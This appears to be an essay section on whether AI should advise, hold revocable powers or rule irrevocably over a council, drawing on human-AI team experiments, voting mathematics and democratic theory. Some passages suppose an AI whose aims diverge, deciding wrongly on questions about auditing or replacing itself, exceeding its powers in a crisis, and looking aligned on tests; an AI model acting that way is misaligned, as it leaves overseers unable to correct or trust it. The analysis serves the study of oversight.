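Experiments on people working with AI seem to be evidence against adding human votes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

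Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 for mostly older systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that, in those earlier data, combining people with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which an AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and human-AI teams 69%. In a vote between two members, the better judge should always prevail, so these teams should have reached 73%. They fell 4 points short, as they would have if people had ignored the AI and used their own judgment on about 22% of questions (0.22 × (73 − 55) ≈ 4).

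These losses don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that every vote has its proper weight. People who choose when to accept the AI's advice can give their own opinion far more weight than it deserves. The experiments are evidence against giving the weaker judge the final decision, but they don't show that the weaker judge's vote is worthless.

Giving a reviewer the final say over an AI becomes riskier as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and a reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes but also rejects 2% of its correct answers. The reviewer prevents 0.8 mistakes per hundred decisions and adds almost two, so accuracy falls to 97.8%. This reviewer would improve accuracy only if they rejected fewer than about 0.8% of correct answers.

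Human opinions are also less useful if people form them after seeing the AI's answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. A council that wants its members' votes to be independent evidence should collect them before revealing the AI's recommendation.

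There is evidence that people can improve on a stronger AI's answers. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, the people were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. People who could talk with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and they also improved on questions that it could not solve by itself. In a second set of experiments, people received the AI's advice with an explanation but couldn't reply. They did worse than people without advice on every question the AI got wrong.

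Conversation therefore seems to make a difference. But GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, which left people room to improve on it, whereas an AI that was 99% accurate would get only 1% wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and the AI handled different parts of a task. They treat the benefit of dividing tasks as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

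### When the AI's aims diverge

So far the AI has wanted what the council wants. Suppose instead that its aims diverge from the council's on a share m of questions, and that it then picks the option that is wrong for the council. As with an adviser who may be hostile, its accuracy falls from 0.99 to

0.99 × (1 − m).

If m is 1%, the AI is right 98.0% of the time, and it takes ten unanimous councillors who are each right 60% of the time to outweigh it, rather than twelve. If m is 5%, seven are enough. An AI that would otherwise be right 99.9% of the time falls to 98.9% if m is 1%, slightly below a fully aligned AI at 99%.

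This formula favors the AI too much because it treats the AI's failures as randomly scattered. They would instead cluster in the decisions that matter to the AI. Suppose a council makes 1,000 decisions, and ten of them concern the AI's own powers, such as whether to audit or replace it. Each of these ten is as important as a hundred ordinary decisions. If the AI gets 99% of the ordinary decisions right and all ten of the others wrong, it is right 98% of the time, but only 49% when the decisions are weighted by importance.

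The council could keep those ten decisions for itself if it could identify them beforehand. A trial period might not help, because the AI would be 99% accurate in a trial that included no such decisions. Nobody could then outvote the AI, as with any expert who decides alone.

The value of m outside a test depends on whether alignment training, which is meant to give a model the right aims, carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training was quite unlike the test. Training on cases that resembled the test also raised test scores but did not improve results on separate audits. Good behaviour on a test can therefore make m look smaller than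 it is, especially if developers have trained the model on similar cases.

*Model Spec Midtraining*, another 2026 project on the same blog, taught models to understand the document that describes how they should behave, which improved how they generalised from later alignment training. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. So m may well be small for today's models on everyday tasks. But this is weak evidence about an AI with the power to settle a government's decisions, because that AI would face choices that no current model has faced.

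### Copies and panels

A council that distrusts a single answer could ask the AI a hundred times, or run a hundred copies, and take the majority. This removes random slips but not a mistake that the model usually makes, and if the model has aims of its own, every copy has them too.

As Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) explain in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, repeated answers from one model to one question can be independent draws, but the probability of a correct answer depends on the question. Extra copies therefore make the majority less accurate on questions the model usually gets wrong, just as extra doctors do on a hospital's misleading cases. Suppose each copy is right 95% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 45% of the time on the rest, for an average of 90%. A majority of five copies is right 94.0% of the time, but a majority of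 101 is right only 91.6% of the time, and accuracy falls towards 90% as more copies are added. Five separate judges with independent errors, each right 90% of the time on every question, would have a correct majority 99.1% of the time.

Models from different developers make a better panel than copies of one model, but given the measured correlations, a panel of nine can be equivalent to little more than two independent votes. In one group of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

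People who consult several AIs face a further difficulty, because they see the votes but not the correct answer. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often K independent advisers, each right with probability p, visibly disagree, meaning that each option gets at least two votes. With q = 1 − p, the probability is

1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p).

If twenty advisers are each independently right 90% of the time, at least two of them will be wrong on 61% of questions, although the majority will be right more than 99.999% of the time. Someone who took disagreement as a sign of failure would lose confidence in an excellent panel on most questions.

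When advisers are less accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to split visibly than to have a correct majority. This happens from 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time, and from six if each is right 60% of the time. It never happens if each is right at least 80% of the time. As the panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K, and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel like p^K. The 80% limit is where these rates are equal, because 2√(pq) = p gives p = 4q, or 80%.

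A user is still right to be less confident after a close vote. Among 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Even a unanimous vote can mislead if the advisers share mistakes, as in the example of the five loan officers.

### Many different AIs

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that groups of diverse AIs are more likely to make major discoveries than one superintelligent system. Such groups can explore more possibilities and are less likely to settle too early on a promising but wrong idea. For example, doctors long blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, but the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived because a few researchers kept working on it. Some members of a group can also take risks while others check the results.

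Singer and Garzino Demo argue that telling one model to play devil's advocate is useful but not enough, because any gap in its training data will generally affect its internal critics too. They recommend also using models with different training data and architectures, so that the models' errors are less likely to coincide.

Their argument is mainly about search, which differs from voting. If five independent AIs each have a 30% chance of solving a problem, at least one will succeed 83% of the time. One success is enough if the group can recognise a correct solution, as it can with a computer-checked proof, but a majority vote would be right only 16% of the time. Diversity is therefore most valuable where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which is rarely true when a council is deciding whether to build a bypass. The council could still use diverse AIs to propose routes that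 nobody had considered, and then choose between them in some other way.

Even in search, several agents don't always do better than one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, cite recent studies in which systems of several language-model agents often failed to beat a good single agent. Many such systems may lack the kind of diversity Singer and Garzino Demo have in mind, so these results only partly test their proposal.

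### Knowledge the AI doesn't have

An older argument against a single decider is that it would lack information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather all the knowledge needed to run an economy, because much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. For example, a shopkeeper knows which regular customer wants peppermint ice cream, and a haulier knows which lorry will return half empty. An AI that lacks such facts will make mistakes, however well it reasons.

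Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI changes what a central decider can know. Software can now extract local knowledge from sales records, transcripts and sensors, and a single system can process far more of it than any human manager. Their model compares a headquarters that owns N branches with branches that belong to their managers. If local knowledge can't leave the branch, local ownership is better, because headquarters can't use the branch without the manager, and managers who own their branches have more reason to learn about their customers. If it can be transferred, central ownership is better whenever

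λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)),

where λ is the factor by which central coordination raises the value of a manager's effort, α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve without headquarters, and K is the number of branches headquarters can keep track of. Take 100 cafés with α at 0.2. If headquarters can follow 50 of them, the condition requires λ to exceed 2.41. If AI lets it follow all 100, λ need only exceed 1.20.

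The model concerns ownership and incentives, but the reply also weakens the case for voting as a way to gather information. A resident who knows that a bridge floods every spring can report it, which gives the AI much more information than a yes-or-no vote would. Knowledge of what people want is also local, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may never learn it perfectly.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list cases in which local deciders may keep an advantage. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, and people often generalise better than AI from a few examples. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though local decisions may remain better in periods when conditions change faster than a central system can follow.

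## Whether being right more often gives a right to decide

Suppose the council's AI really is right more often than any councillor, any vote of the residents, or any combination of the two. It still doesn't follow that people must obey it. How much an argument about authority matters also depends on which of three arrangements the council has in mind:

- **Advice:** the AI recommends an option and the council votes.
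- **Revocable delegation:** the AI's decisions take effect without a vote, but the council can overrule the AI or take its powers back.
- **Irrevocable rule:** the AI decides, and nobody can overrule or remove it.

All three lead to the same decisions except when the council wants to do something other than what the AI recommends.

### A right to competent decisions

Epistocracy is rule by those most likely to make correct decisions. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, defends a moderate version by comparing voters with jurors. He imagines one jury that ignores the trial, another that believes bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that defendants have no duty to accept such verdicts and governments may not enforce them, even if they are correct. Because elections also impose momentous decisions on people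 who can't refuse them, he concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate and that governments should let only competent citizens vote, perhaps after an exam.

This principle gives an AI decider less support than it might seem to. It sets a minimum standard, and a council that studies the evidence carefully can meet it even if an AI would be right more often. The standard also applies to each decision separately. Brennan points out that a court can't justify a careless verdict by showing that the same jurors decided other cases well. Likewise, an AI's average accuracy doesn't justify its decisions on a kind of question it handles badly.

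Brennan's other, instrumental argument is that excluding the least competent voters would probably lead to better and more just policies. This argument applies directly to AI. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman says that anyone who values democracy only for its results must accept a moral obligation to let an AI decide if it reliably made better decisions.

Brennan admits that nobody knows how well voter exams would work, since the party in power might use them to exclude its opponents. He suggests trying them first in one American state, such as New Hampshire. The same caution about AI would favour letting a council take back any decisions it delegates to AI, because the council can learn from a trial only if it can still act on the result.

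### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz defends what he calls the service conception of authority, which holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. One condition is that people conform better to those reasons if they let the authority guide them than if they don't. Another, the independence condition, is that conforming to the reasons matters more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself.

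For example, homeowners have reason to want a roof that won't collapse. If following the building inspector's rules leads to safer roofs than homeowners' own calculations would, the inspector meets the first condition. The inspector also meets the independence condition, because few people care about calculating roof loads for themselves. A computer that could pick the ideal spouse for everyone might meet the first condition but fail the independence condition.

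An AI could therefore have authority on some subjects and not on others, even if nobody understood its reasoning. If it shares people's aims and is more accurate than they are, it easily meets the first condition. It is harder to tell whether governing a city is more like building a roof, where getting the right answer matters most, or choosing a spouse, where it matters more that people decide for themselves.

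Critics object that good guidance isn't enough to give a right to decide. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's first condition doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. Others say that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one.

Raz's view supports deference only as long as people can check the decider. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that people who can't follow an authority's reasoning must judge it by its track record. A very capable AI might change society so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the statistics people use to judge it. Legislatures evaluate central banks even though the banks change the economies they manage, so this difficulty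 is one of degree. It still makes Raz's view a poor argument for irrevocable rule, under which people could do nothing if the AI stopped serving them.

### Experts and bosses

Knowing what people should do is different from having a right to make them do it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for confusing the two, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than a patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

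Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others, but he argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Qualified views include many that are mistaken, but not crazy or vicious ones. Suppose one religion is true, and its followers therefore know best how to govern. If knowledge gave them authority, even people who reasonably reject that religion would have to obey them.

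Estlund can therefore make this objection without doubting the AI's accuracy himself, as long as some citizens could reasonably doubt it. Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) makes the same point about rule by economists or college graduates. Citizens might suspect, for instance, that an AI trained by one company had biases that its tests missed.

The best reply is that good enough evidence could make such doubts unreasonable. Brennan argues that if there were indisputable proof that a voter exam identified competent voters, no reasonable person could object to it. An AI might build up such a record in predicting floods, but it could hardly do so in judging whether a tax is fair, because nobody has the correct answers to check its judgments against.

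In Estlund's view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance, in a way that all qualified points of view can recognise. Fairness doesn't explain that authority, since tossing a coin between two policies would be just as fair as a vote. Similarly, jailers must respect a properly reached jury verdict even if it is wrong. More accurate procedures may exist, but they would also have to be generally acceptable. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us", but Estlund doesn't base democracy's authority on numbers.

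Brennan instead replies that defenders of epistocracy need only argue that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. Societies already accept something similar when they set a voting age, although some 17-year-olds would vote more competently than some adults. This reply works better for voter exams than for AI rule, because an exam would leave the citizens who pass in charge, while an AI decider would itself be a boss. Its supporters therefore need the positive argument that Brennan avoids.

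In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) raises a harder challenge to the objection. Adults may overrule young children and deny them the vote because children are much less competent. If a competence gap justifies that, a large enough gap might justify letting an AI overrule adults. Estlund answers that a gap alone is probably not enough, because being even more competent than a quite competent adult doesn't entitle anyone to overrule that adult. However, voters decide for other people as well as themselves, so they have a weaker claim to make their own mistakes than someone choosing a diet.

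Estlund acknowledges that the challenge also applies to his own defence of democracy. If an AI would make far more just decisions, a defender of democracy must explain why satisfying every qualified point of view, including the mistaken ones, is worth the injustice. The objection is therefore hardest to defend when voters are about to make a disastrous decision.

None of this counts against advice, since an adviser has no authority to decide. Revocable delegation can also meet the objection if citizens authorise it through a procedure they accept, as when a legislature gives powers to a central bank. Irrevocable rule is much harder to justify, because later generations would have to obey an AI they never authorised and couldn't remove.

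### Which ideas of democracy leave room for AI

Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% among Britons, 40% among Americans and above 75% among Chinese respondents.

Lechterman describes several ways AI could take part in government. Chatbots could run for office, as one called Alisa tried to in Russia in 2018. The physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving each citizen a personal bot that would negotiate laws with everyone else's. Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" based on preferences inferred from citizens' purchases, travel and online activity. In what Lechterman calls an "algocracy", an AI would govern by its own judgment of justice and the common good, overriding popular preferences where necessary.

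How much room there is for such systems depends on what makes democracy valuable.

| Why democracy is valuable | Room for AI rule |
|---|---|
| It satisfies citizens' preferences fairly | Considerable, if the AI can learn what people really want, which may differ from what they click on |
| It produces good results | As much as the AI's results justify |
| It prevents some citizens from ranking above others | Perhaps considerable, since the AI isn't a member of society |
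| Citizens develop their views by debating in public | Little, if the AI replaces the debate |
| Citizens can see their society as their own creation | Little, even if the AI governs well |

The third row is the most surprising, because people often reject rule by experts on grounds of equality. Giving educated people extra votes would rank them above their neighbours, whereas an AI that made the decisions could leave all citizens equally powerless. But this is true only if no person controls the AI. If the company that trains it can change the AI's aims, the company's owners have power over everyone else, and the equality objection applies again.

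Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI rule. Donahue offers a new one, the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, which is that epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together. Suppose the citizens of one country argue for decades about the death penalty and finally vote to abolish it, while in another country an AI abolishes it on its first day. The second country also has the better law, but its citizens didn't achieve it themselves.

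This objection would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake and that people could still remove. The best reply is that other people may suffer for the sake of the achievement. In the first country, prisoners died while the voters were making up their minds. Lechterman similarly says that many people might give up the chance to see society as their own creation if AI rule greatly reduced injustice.

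The objection is more convincing as a reason to keep some decisions than as a reason to keep them all. A people could let an AI set interest rates and still decide for itself about punishment and war. It could also take advice and keep the final decision, although this achieves less if it approves every recommendation without thinking.

### Whether politics has answers to get right

A council can defer to the more accurate judge only if its questions have correct answers. Innerarity (2023) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* that most political questions don't have them. Algorithms can solve problems that somebody has already defined, but in politics people disagree about what the problem is, which goals matter and what the evidence means. They often have to decide even though they have consulted every expert and it still isn't clear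 what to do.

Part of this argument depends on doubting what AI can do, and that part has become less convincing. Innerarity describes algorithms as following if-then rules, reducing everything to binary categories and ignoring context. But current language models routinely interpret ambiguous requests and help people define their problems. They still struggle with some tasks that require judgment, as Epoch AI's tests showed, but better models might handle those too.

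The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the AI's limitations. If residents disagree about whether a quiet neighbourhood matters more than a shorter drive to work, even perfect traffic forecasts won't settle whether to build a bypass. Innerarity adds that democracy usually makes better decisions than its alternatives but that its legitimacy ultimately comes from popular authorisation.

One could reply that this argument doesn't prove "impossibility", because an AI could still settle the factual part of each decision, which is often large. Innerarity also says that pluralism and criticism protect people from error and make correct answers more likely. If political questions have correct answers in that sense, an AI might find them more often than voters do.

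An AI that inferred people's values would face a further objection. In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Catalan university UOC, Innerarity criticises a "democracy of recommendations", which would infer what citizens want from their digital footprints, much as Amazon recommends products. He argues that what people want depends on what they say they want. For example, a person who orders takeaway every night may still vote for a tax on junk food.

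Someone must also decide which values the AI should have. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why this is difficult to leave to experts. If everyone were certain which values were correct, developers could justify an AI's values by showing that they were correct. Because nobody is certain, advocates of democratic approaches want a political justification instead, in which the people affected help choose the values. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either experts or votes are enough alone and suggest combining them. For example, experts might add considerations that the public had missed.

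### When people can no longer check the decider

Rost considers a hypothetical AI whose abilities far exceed those of any human institution. It has authority over a limited field, such as monitoring treaties, and at least tries to do its job. Human institutions can override it and must renew its mandate periodically. On paper, this is revocable delegation. Rost tests the arrangement on six dimensions and finds structural failures on the first four in this table, which come from the gap in ability itself rather than from current technical limits.

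| Dimension | Problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens may be unable to follow the AI's reasons | New political theory |
| Non-domination | The AI could interfere with people at will, even if it never does | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity (deciding things as locally as possible) | The AI does almost everything better, so its powers keep growing | Better institutions |
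| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge the AI's explanations or be sure that sanctions work | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | The AI must accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress |

Rost's argument depends mainly on people losing the ability to check the AI, not on doubts about its accuracy. Even if a central bank explains its decisions poorly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one. But if overseers can't tell whether the AI is doing well, questioning it and replacing it both become useless.

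Rost considers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection, because some of the failures follow almost directly from how Rost describes the case. For example, a single AI is by definition a single point of failure, and Rost accepts that several AIs checking one another might do better.

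Rost also treats failure on any one of the six dimensions as enough to reject a proposal, but admits that existing institutions don't fully satisfy them all. The results therefore don't show that the AI would be worse than the government it replaced. Not every highly accurate AI is beyond human understanding, either. People can often check an argument they could never have found, and much of Rost's case wouldn't apply to an AI that gave them arguments they could check.

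### Keeping the power to say no

Advice can turn into rule if people lose the ability to judge it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limitations and didn't let its scores determine the sentence. Rost notes that the distinction between informing a sentence and determining it works because judges can still form their own opinion. If they couldn't, they would be giving official approval to the program's decisions.

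Revocable delegation can become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome. Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislatures that see the AI do well in one field might keep giving it others. In a crisis, the AI might exceed its powers and receive approval afterwards because it succeeded. Because policies affect one another, it could always find a reason to extend its remit. After a few decades, the council might still have the legal right to dismiss the AI but no staff who could do the AI's work.

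Ancient Rome limited its dictators to six months in office. An AI's powers could likewise expire unless the council voted to renew them, although this would help only if the council could enforce the deadline. Another safeguard, which Anne Jeffrey suggests in defending what she calls limited epistocracy, is for expert institutions to give citizens several options they can act on. For instance, the AI might rule out bypass routes that would flood and let residents choose among the rest.

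The strongest argument for irrevocable rule by an AI is that people might wrongly dismiss a good one. Suppose a council is right 80% of the time without the AI and 99% with it. Dismissing the AI by mistake lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points. But if the AI's aims change and it starts deciding wrongly every time, dismissing it raises accuracy by 80 points. If the council would always notice such a change, irrevocable rule is more accurate only if a mistaken dismissal is more than about four times as likely as the change. If the council would notice only half the time, a mistaken dismissal need only be more than about twice as likely. This comparison still overstates the case for irrevocable rule, because the council can reinstate a good AI it dismissed by mistake.
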